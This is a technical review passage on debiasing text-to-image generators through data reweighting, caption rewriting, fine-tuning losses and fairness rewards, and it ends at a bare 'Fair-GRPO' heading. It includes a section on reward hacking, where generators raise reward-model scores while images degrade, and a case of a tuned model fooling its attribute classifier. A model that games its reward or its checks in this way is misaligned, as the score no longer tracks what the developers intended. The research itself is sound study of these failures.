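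Choi and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with BigGAN, a pre-diffusion image generator. In one experiment, the biased set was 90% women, and the balanced reference set ranged from a tenth of the biased set's size to the same size. Compared with weighting all images equally, reweighting cut the fairness discrepancy by 49.3% on average. The reduction was 23.9% when the biased set was 80% women, and 32.5% when the groups combined gender with hair colour (black or other). Image quality fell slightly. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the biased images were still useful. Choi and colleagues warn that better balance between groups can come with less variety within the rare ones, because the model learns those groups from fewer original images.

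Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* that plain weights work less well for diffusion models. With few reference images and many pixels to compare, the classifier becomes overconfident about whether an image came from the reference set or the biased one. In a face dataset with 80% women, it gave more than three-quarters of the biased images a weight below 0.01, so the generator could learn almost nothing from them.

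Their solution uses the noise that diffusion training adds to images. Noisy images from the two sets look more alike, so the classifier's odds become less extreme. Kim and colleagues train a classifier that also takes the noise level t as input, and calculate a separate weight w_t for each level. They also change what the generator learns to predict. A diffusion model learns the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and on biased data that direction leads towards the majority group. The method adds a correction:

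∇ log w_t(x) = ∇ log p_ref,t(x) − ∇ log p_biased,t(x)

This turns the direction away from the biased distribution and towards the reference one. Most of the benefit came from the correction when Kim and colleagues tested each part on CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs. They used FID, which measures how far generated images are from a comparison set of images (lower is better). With the smallest reference set, the weights alone raised FID from 12.99 to 13.27, the correction alone lowered it to 11.62, and the two together lowered it to 11.51.

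The next table shows their results on CelebA with a reference set 5% the size of the dataset. The FD column gives each row's fairness discrepancy from four equal shares, calculated from the shares in that row.

| Training method | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (no model) | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 0.29 | – |
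| Unweighted | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.25 | 3.55 |
| Plain weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.15 | 2.43 |
| Noise-dependent weights and correction | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.08 | 2.82 |

The new method came almost as close to equal shares as training on the reference set alone, and it had a better FID. But these models took no text prompts. For a text-to-image model, the reference set would need the target shares within every occupation and setting. A set with equal numbers of men and women won't balance the images generated for "nurse" if all its nurses are women. Building a suitable set at that scale would require much of the labelling that the method was meant to avoid.

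### The DALL·E 2 filter

Importance reweighting is easier when the developer already has a large reference set. OpenAI had one when it prepared the data for DALL·E 2, as it described in 2022. The company filtered violent and sexual images out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the filters to catch nearly all such images even if they also discarded many harmless ones, and they removed about 5% of the dataset. To test the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

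The filtered version produced less explicit content but was more skewed. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version already generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women more often in sexualised contexts, and that the filters may have been biased in what they flagged. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, which supported the idea that the filters removed more images of women.

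By those figures, the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by less than a tenth, which seems too little to explain the change in the images of chief executives. The loss was probably much greater for some kinds of caption than for others, though OpenAI gave no count for captions about executives.

OpenAI explained its reweighting method with an example about cats and dogs. If a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Doubling the training loss for each dog image restores the original balance, as if each one appeared twice.

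For real images, OpenAI used a classifier, as Choi and colleagues did, with the unfiltered data as the reference. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cats and dogs example, an ideal classifier given only the species would give dogs a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and cats a weight of (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, which is again a ratio of two to one.

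The classifier had to be fairly weak, so OpenAI trained only a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model. Every image that passes the filter is in both the filtered and unfiltered datasets, and removing the others raises the probability of each remaining image by the same factor. The exact weights would therefore be identical for all remaining images and would correct nothing. A weaker classifier recognises broad categories instead, and gives extra weight to remaining images that resemble the removed ones.

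OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model (trained it further) with these weights. On the examples where OpenAI had seen amplified bias, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered version. In the weighted training captions, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" each shrank to about 1%. OpenAI gave no gender shares for the generated images.

The reweighting aimed to match the unfiltered data rather than to reach parity, so complete success would have restored that data's own surplus of male chief executives. OpenAI treated the bias in the original dataset as a separate problem.

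Filters for image quality can also skew a dataset. Many developers keep only the image-caption pairs that CLIP scores as a good match. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this step in DataComp, which starts from 12.8 billion web pairs and keeps the 30% with the highest scores. The filter discarded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data related to Western countries. Some of the groups with the highest removal rates were already rare in the raw data. Hong and colleagues did not measure the effect on image generators. A developer could offset such a filter by reweighting the remaining pairs, as OpenAI did, without restoring the badly captioned ones.

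### Rewriting captions

Rewriting captions can change what a model associates with a prompt without adding or removing images. Seshadri and colleagues suggest making training captions more like real prompts. In their engineer example, deleting every gender word would raise the share of women among images captioned simply "engineer" from 10% to 25%, which is the share of women among all the engineers. Reaching parity would also require weights or new images. A model trained without the phrase "female engineer" might also follow explicit requests for one less reliably.

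*TrueSkin* (2025) describes the opposite change, fine-tuning SDXL on images with captions that explicitly described skin tone. A captioning model wrote the captions for the real photographs. Before fine-tuning, SDXL often drew brown skin when the prompt asked for dark skin, and the rest of the scene could darken skin that the prompt described as light. Both errors shrank during training. This method improves the response to prompts that specify skin tone, but it doesn't determine which skin tones appear when the prompt doesn't specify one. To address both cases, a developer could train on each image with two captions, one that mentions skin tone and one that omits it.

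### Fine-tuning on balanced or synthetic images

Training a large generator from scratch for every new data mix is expensive, so researchers often fine-tune a trained model on a smaller, balanced set. If they can't find enough suitable photographs, they can generate images instead. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues did this at Runway, which develops image and video generators, in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023). They wrote prompts from a template that combined 170 professions and 57 ethnicities with gender, age, clothing, location and type of shot. GPT-3.5 added detail to the prompts, and SDXL generated about 89,000 images from them.

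They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the set in two ways, either keeping the words for gender and ethnicity in the captions or removing them. They tested each model by generating ten images for each of 340 neutral prompts.

| Model | Captions used for fine-tuning | Women | Light / medium / dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No fine-tuning | 31% | 81 / 2 / 18% |
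| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With gender and ethnicity | 47% | 57 / 12 / 32% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Without gender and ethnicity | 61% | 61 / 21 / 18% |
| SDXL | No fine-tuning | 32% | 91 / 1 / 8% |
| SDXL | With gender and ethnicity | 31% | 85 / 2 / 14% |
| SDXL | Without gender and ethnicity | 38% | 74 / 14 / 12% |

In both models, removing the words from the captions had the larger effect on gender. This would be expected from the findings of Seshadri and colleagues, because captions that omit gender are closer to neutral prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it overcorrected, producing 61% women after training on a roughly equal split. Esposito and colleagues apply the four-fifths rule by requiring at least 0.8 women for every man. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result passes with a ratio of 1.57, but the ratio of men to women, 0.64, would fail the same threshold.

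Relative improvements make some of these changes sound larger than they are. The reported 100% gain in skin-tone fairness for SDXL means that the number of dark-skinned people rose from 8 to 16 for every 100 light-skinned people. The skin-tone figures are also rough, since the classifier, BLIP-2, agreed with human labels on only 63.4% of a test sample, compared with 99.9% for gender.

Esposito and colleagues left open why SDXL changed so little. One plausible reason is that SDXL itself had generated the training images. When the captions still named gender and ethnicity, fine-tuning mostly used images the model would already have generated for similar words, so it had little new to learn until those words were removed.

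The mix of skin tones in the fine-tuning data mattered more than the number of images. When Esposito and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 11,900 images of only dark-skinned people, 81% of the people it generated had dark skin. Fine-tuning on a balanced set of 35,600 images produced 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin, which was much closer to equal shares than the results from the full set of 89,000 images. However, BLIP-2 both selected the images for these sets and labelled the results, so its errors could make the generated skin tones appear to match the training data more closely than they did.

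Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the mixture of real and generated faces they had used to train their attribute classifiers. This raised the near-worst-case diversity score from 0.371 to 0.472 but reduced image quality.

Synthetic images also carry over the biases of the model that made them. A developer can set the exact share of each group, but how each group looks still depends on the generator. The Runway template offered only work clothes and "ethnic clothes" as clothing options, so a model trained on such images could learn to show more people from minority groups and to dress them in costume.

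Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that balanced sets generated with Stable Diffusion to train image classifiers often fail to match the original data. Before generating images, they fine-tuned the generator on real images of each group, in some cases training a separate model for each cluster of similar images within a group. Classifiers trained on the resulting images did better on average than those trained on ordinary Stable Diffusion output. The approach still needs enough real images of every group for fine-tuning.

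### Missing labels, rare groups and repeated images

The attributes that most need balancing often lack labels. In LAION-400M, for example, race labels were missing for over half of the people analysed. When Girrbach and colleagues kept only their classifier's most confident race labels, the proportion of white people rose, so discarding uncertain cases may worsen the imbalance.

Some combinations of group and occupation hardly appear in the data. Girrbach and colleagues could not establish how racial bias passes from the data to the models, because too few images of people who were not white were paired with the words they studied. Generating images doesn't fully solve this, because the Runway template allows just over a million combinations of terms, and 89,000 images can cover fewer than one in ten of them.

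Giving rare images large weights also risks memorisation, because the model sees the same pictures many times. In a separate check on models that preceded DALL·E 2, OpenAI generated images for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred near-exact copies of training images, all of which had many near-duplicates in the dataset. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter, and found no copies when it repeated the test. Most of the copied images were simple graphics, so the risk for photographs of people is less certain. But repeating the few available pictures of a rare group creates the same kind of repetition that led to copying in OpenAI's models, and those pictures may show identifiable people.

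Even a perfectly balanced dataset doesn't guarantee balanced outputs, because the skew also depends on network depth, which Hakemi and colleagues varied, and on sampler settings, which Roos and colleagues varied. A developer therefore can't calculate the right data mix in advance, and has to train a model, measure its outputs, adjust the data and retrain after each adjustment.

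## Fine-tuning with a distribution-matching loss

A developer can shorten this cycle of training, measuring and retraining by measuring each group's share during training and using the result as the training signal. The difficulty is that fairness belongs to a set of images, while the usual loss scores images one at a time. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that training adds to a picture, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

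loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy picture at noise level t, c the embedding of the prompt, and ε_θ the prediction of a network with weights θ. The formula considers each image separately, but a picture of a male doctor contributes to an error only if nearly all the other doctors are men too.

A loss that scores a whole set of images can't simply count the women, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights). A classifier's average probability of "female" does give a gradient, but the model could bring that average to 50% by giving every doctor an androgynous face. A usable loss therefore has to turn the target for the set into a definite label for each image.

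### Target labels for a batch

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, designed such a loss and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model generates a batch of images from one neutral prompt of the form "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". The batch has 24 images when the attribute is gender. A frozen copy of the original model generates a second batch from the same prompt and the same starting noise.
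2. A face detector finds the largest face in each new image, and an attribute classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to each group.
3. An assignment procedure gives the images target labels.
4. The loss compares the classifier's probabilities with the labels, and its gradient updates the model.

The third step uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. The cost of giving an image a label is the distance between the classifier's probabilities for that image, pᵢ, and the label written as a vector, such as (1, 0) for a man and (0, 1) for a woman. Given one label per image, the procedure looks for the cheapest matching σ:

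σ* = argmin_σ Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − u_σ(i)‖

Suppose a batch has ten images, eight of men and two of women, and the target is 50/50. The simplest approach is to assign five male and five female labels. The assignment that best fits the classifier's predictions gives female labels to both women and to the three men rated most likely to be women. Three images then have to change, the minimum needed for an even split.

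Shen and colleagues chose a looser rule. They draw each label at random from the target distribution, like ten coin tosses, match the labels to the images to fit the classifier's predictions as closely as possible, and average the result over the possible draws. If a draw contains K female labels, the K images with the highest female scores from the classifier receive them. The third-ranked image therefore gets a female label whenever K is at least three, which happens in 94.5% of draws. Each image keeps its more frequent label, but only if that label's probability reaches a threshold (0.8 for gender).

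| Rank by "female" probability | Current image | Chance of a female label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 99.9% | Female |
| 2 | Woman | 98.9% | Female |
| 3 | Man | 94.5% | Female |
| 4 | Man | 82.8% | Female |
| 5 | Man | 62.3% | None |
| 6 | Man | 37.7% | None |
| 7 | Man | 17.2% | Male |
| 8 | Man | 5.5% | Male |
| 9 | Man | 1.1% | Male |
| 10 | Man | 0.1% | Male |

Only two men have to change under this rule, and the two images in the middle get no label. A later batch with four women and six men would need no changes. Some tolerance is sensible because ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so a fixed split would keep forcing changes on a generator that was already balanced. With the real batch size of 24, no image has to change if the number of women is between 10 and 14.

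The full loss adds two terms that preserve content:

L = L_align + λ_img × L_img + λ_face × L_face

L_align is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier gives a lower probability to the target label. L_img penalises differences between each new image and the frozen model's image from the same noise, measured with CLIP and with DINO, a vision model trained on images without captions. L_face penalises faces that are far from the nearest real face in a photographic dataset, which discourages distorted features. In the gender experiment, λ_img is 8 if the original image already shows the target group. If the person has to change, the weight drops to 1.6 for the background and 0.32 for the face, so the model can alter the face more freely than the rest of the picture.

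### Tracing the loss back through the sampler

The labels apply to finished images, but the network only predicts noise, about 20 times per image. Training therefore has to trace the loss back through every sampling step. Each prediction affects the final image both directly and indirectly, by changing the input to all later steps. The indirect effects multiply from step to step, so if each step enlarged a small change by 50%, 19 steps would enlarge it more than 2,000-fold.

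Shen and colleagues found that the exact gradient does explode in this way. In a simple test, where the aim was to reproduce one fixed image, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Their solution starts from a formula for the final image in its compressed form, z₀:

z₀ = −Σ_t A_t × ε_θ(c, z_t, t) + terms that depend only on random noise

They treat each half-finished image z_t as a fixed input, which removes the indirect effects, and set every coefficient A_t to 1 so that all steps count equally. The adjusted gradient is then simply:

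∂z₀/∂θ ≈ −Σ_t ∂ε_θ(c, z_t, t)/∂θ

This is no longer the true gradient, but it reduced the loss in the same test. Removing the indirect effects was enough to make training work, and equalising the coefficients made it steadier.

### Results, and the "balanced dataset" description

Shen and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the text encoder with 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference in share between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. Its maximum is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race.

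| Model | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Trained for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Trained for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 83/17, and 0.16 to 58/42. With 60 images per occupation, even a balanced generator would score about 0.10 on average by chance, so the model trained for both attributes is closer to parity than its score suggests. The race result is harder to interpret because Shen and colleagues merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group, which hides any skew among the three. HoloFair's merged category has the same problem.

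The target can also be uneven. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues aimed for 75% younger and 25% older people, with the boundary at about 40, while still balancing gender and race. The share of older people averaged 24.8%. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by drawing young white women and old Black men.

The method was less effective on free-form prompts. On 40 web captions that mention an occupation, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", gender bias was 0.32, twice as high as on the template prompts, and race bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Adding 150 such captions to the training prompts, along with sports and personal descriptions, helped with race. On 19 new captions, race bias fell from 0.37 to 0.19, but gender bias fell only from 0.41 to 0.31. The model trained on this wider mix also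 seemed more likely to blend male and female features in one face.

Shen and colleagues fine-tune the model on images it generates from a list of text prompts, and these images are as skewed as the model is at that point in training. They use photographs of real people only to train the classifiers and to provide reference faces. *LightFair* (2025), which presents an alternative that needs less computation, describes their method as fine-tuning on balanced data, but the original paper doesn't support that description. Esposito and colleagues did fine-tune on a set of images whose mix they had chosen.

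The difference matters for groups that a model never draws. *Debias Anything* (2026) cites measurements in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only women for "nurse" under all four prompt templates. An adapter trained on the model's own pictures of nurses would have almost no examples of men. Shen and colleagues' assignment step would still label some of the women as male, and the classifier's gradient would indicate how to change their faces.

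The main drawback is the compute it requires. Each experiment on gender or race took about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, mostly because every round has to generate images and backpropagate the loss through the sampler.

### Fair Mapping: a small network after the text encoder

In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (AAAI 2025), Li, Hu and colleagues avoid generating images during training. They leave the generator unchanged and insert a stack of eight linear layers, M, between the text encoder and the denoising network. For each occupation, they take the embedding f of a neutral prompt ("an image of a doctor") and the embeddings fⱼ of prompts that name a group ("an image of a male doctor"). M maps these to v = M(f) and vⱼ = M(fⱼ).

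Training minimises L_text + λ × L_fair. With |A| as the number of groups, the first term keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones:

L_text = (‖v − f‖² + Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − fⱼ‖²) / (|A| + 1)

The second is the standard deviation of the distances from the neutral embedding to the group embeddings:

L_fair = √( (1/|A|) × Σⱼ (d(v, vⱼ) − average distance)² )

If "doctor" lies 4 units from "male doctor" and 6 from "female doctor", L_fair is 1. It is zero when the distances are equal. The idea is that a neutral prompt halfway between the two should favour neither.

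Training on 150 occupations took 50 minutes on one V100, an older GPU. Generating 100 images took 434 seconds, compared with 424 for the unmodified model. But the gain in fairness was modest. The bias score is the typical distance of each group's share from parity. For gender across occupations, it fell from 0.447 to 0.363, which is like moving from a 95/5 split to 86/14. Race bias across occupations fell from 0.260 to 0.223. Gender bias fell more for prompts describing emotions and character, from 0.465 to 0.211. These figures come from the 2023 preprint of *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*. The conference version appears to print some of them under the wrong headings, since the percentages in its text match the preprint's table.

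One of the paper's own tests also casts doubt on the explanation. When Li and colleagues trained with L_text alone, gender bias across occupations still fell to 0.403, about half the full improvement. A network could minimise L_text by returning every embedding unchanged, which would have no effect on bias. Part of the reduction must therefore come from something other than equal distances, such as imperfect copying of the embeddings or chance.

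A detector decides when to apply the network. It finds the training prompt closest to the user's prompt. If the two are close enough, the system replaces the user's prompt with the training prompt, then sends it through M unless it contains a word such as "male". If they aren't close enough, the original prompt bypasses M. The printed pseudocode reverses the rule about attribute words, which must be a mistake, because it would turn off the correction for the prompts that need it.

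The replacement makes the threshold hard to set. A loose threshold could reduce "a doctor reading on a beach" to "an image of a doctor", while a strict one would leave many neutral prompts uncorrected.

### LightFair: tuning the text encoder and delaying its use

LightFair also uses distances, but measures them from the neutral prompt to images of each group. In an initial test with 500 generated images for each of 80 occupations, the images tended to be more skewed when an occupation's distances to typical male and female images in CLIP's space were more unequal.

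For each occupation, LightFair generates equal numbers of images from prompts that name each group, and averages their CLIP embeddings to get one centre per group. An attention step reduces the influence of the background. The description "balanced data" therefore fits LightFair better than it fits the method of Shen and colleagues, although the images only locate the centres and no gradient passes through the sampler. A LoRA adapter on the text encoder then minimises three terms:

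ℓ = ℓ_o + λ₁ × ℓ_q + λ₂ × ℓ_reg

The first, ℓ_o, is the standard deviation of the distances from the neutral prompt to the group centres, and has the same form as L_fair. The second, ℓ_q, is the standard deviation of the distances from each group's own prompt (such as "a female doctor") to that group's centre, so that images of all groups match their prompts equally well. The third keeps the neutral prompt close to the average of all the centres.

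*LightFair* proves that groups have equal shares exactly when they are equally distant from the prompt. The proof assumes that a group's probability depends only on this distance, following a bell-shaped curve. But a real generator has a denoising network between the prompt and the image, and *LightFair*'s measurements show that this network amplifies the text encoder's bias. Equalizing the distances can therefore reduce the skew without removing it.

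The original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising, and the tuned encoder guides the rest. This timing relies on broad shapes emerging from the noise before fine details. They emerge first because they carry much more energy than fine details in natural images, while random noise is equally strong at every scale. In LightFair's examples, a figure recognisable as a doctor forms early, while gender is still almost impossible to make out when 70% of the noise schedule remains. Switching earlier lowered bias but sometimes added irrelevant objects. Switching much later had little effect, because the person's features had already formed.

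The main test covered six occupations. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender bias fell from 0.73 to 0.30 on the scale Shen and colleagues use, which corresponds to a gender split going from about 86/14 to 65/35. Race bias, measured across three groups with a maximum score of 0.67, fell from 0.54 to 0.18. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, gender bias fell from 0.85 to 0.33 and race bias from 0.63 to 0.40.

*LightFair* also compares the cost of the three methods:

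| Method | Trainable weights | Time per training round | Time per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 18.3 million | 14.4 s | 0.070 s |
| Li and colleagues | 0.8 million | 3.6 s | 0.066 s |
| *LightFair* | 3.7 million | 2.4 s | 0.063 s |

LightFair's advantage over the first method is probably smaller than the table shows. The 18.3 million figure matches an adapter on both the text encoder and the denoising network, but Shen and colleagues tuned only the text encoder in their main experiments. Time per round is also a poor measure of total compute, because the methods do different work in each round and need different numbers of rounds.

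### Dependence on the classifier

A model trained against a classifier can learn to change the classifier's output without changing what people see. Shen and colleagues observed this when they tuned the denoising network instead of the text encoder. The gender score was almost the same (0.22, compared with 0.23 for the text encoder), but some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender looked like the other to the lead author. Skin texture also deteriorated. They recommend tuning the text encoder or a few learned words at the start of the prompt, because these affect the person as a whole and have less control over individual pixels. Tuning five learned words alone lowered the gender score to 0.24.

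Training that rewards finished images carries the same risk. Shen and colleagues used a separate classifier for evaluation, which offers some protection, but two classifiers can make the same mistakes. They also acknowledge that a classifier trained on faces may marginalise people with atypical features, and that their method does not address people who are non-binary or of mixed race.

Fair Mapping and LightFair train without an attribute classifier, but they rely on the text encoder, or on CLIP as a whole, to define "male" and "female". Any stereotype in that definition also affects the distances they equalise.

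### Forgetting and weak transfer

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities, which researchers call forgetting. The content-preserving terms are meant to prevent this, but they apply only to the training prompts. Shen and colleagues therefore compared the original and tuned models on 19 prompts written by real users, with six images each. Most pairs looked alike, but some faces and cartoons became less smooth, and the tuned model seemed worse at depicting Snoop Dogg. These were one author's impressions of a small set, and the original model sometimes produced unnatural images too.

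Human raters in Fair Mapping scored how well occupation images matched their prompts, giving the original model an average of 3.68 and the version trained to reduce gender bias 3.08. Larger values of λ distorted the images so badly that bias rose again.

The correction also weakens as prompts move away from the training wording. LightFair's gender score on 30 free-form captions fell only from 0.61 to 0.48, even though the captions mention the same six occupations as the main test. On a version of Stable Diffusion that uses a transformer for denoising, as many newer generators do, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.29. With the prompt "A beautiful painting of woman", Shen and colleagues' tuned model drew more Asian women than before, but did not draw more Black or Indian women.

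### Overriding an attribute the user specified

*EquiSteer* (2026) states that debiasing should change the results for "a photo of a doctor" but not those for "a photo of a male doctor". Shen and colleagues' main training prompts are all neutral, so no part of the loss directly penalises a model that starts to ignore the word "male".

Debiasing can make a model ignore the gender that a prompt specifies. *SANER* (2024) tested a version of CLIP from which an earlier method had removed the direction that separates the genders. With this encoder, Stable Diffusion generated images of men for "A photo of a female doctor". SANER's own method, which also modifies CLIP's text features, kept the requested gender in every test image. Neither method fine-tuned the generator.

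Limited evidence suggests that fine-tuned generators still follow prompts that specify a gender. In the experiment with the painting of a woman, the tuned model of Shen and colleagues drew no men in 36 images. LightFair made no gender errors on four prompts with 20 images each, but a model that ignored the request 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 images for a prompt right. Neither paper gives an error rate for prompts that name a race or skin tone. Jin and colleagues found that generators often get skin tone wrong even without debiasing.

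Fair Mapping protects prompts that name a group better than the other two methods do, since L_text covers these prompts and the detector keeps them away from the network. But the detector checks for separate attribute words, and some nouns already specify a gender, such as "waitress" and "hostess", which Li and colleagues included among their 150 occupations. Their training therefore aims to put men in half the pictures of waitresses, and a model that generates only women for that word counts as completely biased under their bias score.

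## Reinforcement learning with fairness rewards

Shen and colleagues had to backpropagate their loss through the classifier and every sampling step. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it needs only a score for each finished image. Developers already use it for preference tuning, which trains a generator to produce images that people like. Preference tuning can skew who appears in the images, but researchers have also used reinforcement learning to reward demographic balance.

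### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning relies on a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an image for a given prompt. Researchers ask annotators to compare images made from the same prompt, then train the model to give the preferred images higher scores. PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series are widely used examples. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett note in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) that most of the open-weight generators on one popular leaderboard have had some form of preference tuning.

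A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe how it works for image generators:

1. The generator produces a batch of images from one prompt. Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path from noise to image, so the method adds fresh noise along the way. Each step then has a probability that training can raise or lower.
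2. The reward model scores each image.
3. The method turns each score into an advantage, which is (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation.
4. Training makes the steps that led to images with positive advantages more likely, and the steps that led to negative ones less likely.

A further term, the KL penalty, discourages the generator from moving too far from the original model.

The division in the third step can give trivial score differences as much weight as large ones. Four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get exactly the same advantages as four images with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". If a reward model scores one demographic group's faces slightly higher and the images are otherwise alike, that small gap produces as strong a training signal as a large one would.

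### Demographic bias in reward models

Several reward models do have such gaps. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For occupations, images of men tended to score higher in jobs that mostly employ men in the US, and images of women in jobs that mostly employ women. The matching was imperfect because some images also differed in details such as earrings or background.

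The annotators' choices are one likely source of the bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study mainly about video generators, had already found gender and racial preferences in the datasets used to train HPS and PickScore.

To test how optimising for these scores changes images, Abdel Magid and colleagues left three generators unchanged and optimised only the starting noise. They first searched for noise that made the prompt "a photo of a doctor" produce, for example, an Asian woman, then adjusted it step by step to raise the reward. On average, 89.2% of the images of people who were not White turned into images of White people under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. Images of White people almost always remained images of White people. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of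 men.

These starting points were unusual for the generators, so almost any disturbance might have pushed the images back towards the usual output. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the reward instead, Black, Latino and Asian people kept their apparent race more often, which suggests that the reward itself caused much of the shift. Optimising for PickScore had a different effect, raising the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, although the prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a phone.

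Mannering and colleagues retrained two generators, which differs from optimising the noise for one image. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of HPS and a small face generator with PickScore. After three passes through the training data, the faces were noticeably younger and more often female. A classifier also rated them as more attractive, and the ratings varied less, partly because they were approaching the top of the scale. Both experiments used gradients through the reward model instead of GRPO, so the size of the effect could differ under GRPO.

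Mannering and colleagues link these changes to a preference for attractive faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants thought all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removes differences in image quality. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. This held whether they were asked to rank by image quality or by personal taste, though the effect was larger for taste.

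Reward models showed the same tendency when Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes, one at a time, in images of 100 faces. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference models (0.49 to 0.68), but not in CLIP or an aesthetic predictor, neither of which was trained on human preference comparisons. For PickScore, youth had the second-strongest correlation, at 0.56, which is consistent with the younger faces seen after retraining.

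The gender results are opposite, with more women after retraining and more men under ImageReward. The two studies used different reward models and prompts, so there is no reason to expect the same shift in every case. Together, the studies are good evidence that reward models favour some groups, but evidence that fine-tuning on these models reduces demographic variety is still limited.

A reward can also override what the user asked for. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", optimising PixArt-α's starting noise for HPS raised the average attractiveness rating from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the scores before anyone uses them:

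corrected score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

The two constants are chosen so that the corrected score carries as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For one reward model on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, this cut the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer could try the same correction for skin tone or gender, but it would depend on a classifier for that attribute.

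### Rising scores and worse images

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with several rewards. The HPS reward led to oversaturated colours, while a reward based on detecting the requested objects led to simpler scenes. Under every reward, the images still had defects such as duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

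The reward models often failed to penalise these defects. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. An aesthetic predictor did so in only 84.

Training the larger version of Janus-Pro with HPS raised GPT-4o's aesthetic rating of the images from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475. For the smaller version, both ratings rose, with realism going from 0.355 to 0.452, so a flawed reward can still improve a weak model. Hong and colleagues then added a second reward, based on asking a vision-language model whether an image contains artefacts. This raised the larger model's realism rating to 0.661 but reduced the aesthetic gain.

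Other automatic scores may miss the damage that training on a reward can cause. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with a version of HPS as the reward, the images became oversaturated, and the score on a 600-prompt test of prompt following fell from 61.30 to 58.77. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score all rose, though none of them was used as the reward. Debiasing papers often cite such scores as evidence that debiasing preserved image quality.

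Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to compare the images in a batch in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This raised the prompt-following score to 69.46, though part of the gain may come from using a different reward model for the comparisons. Win rates don't remove demographic bias, because if the comparison model usually picks the lighter-skinned of two similar people, the generator will still learn to draw lighter skin.

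### Fair-GRPO

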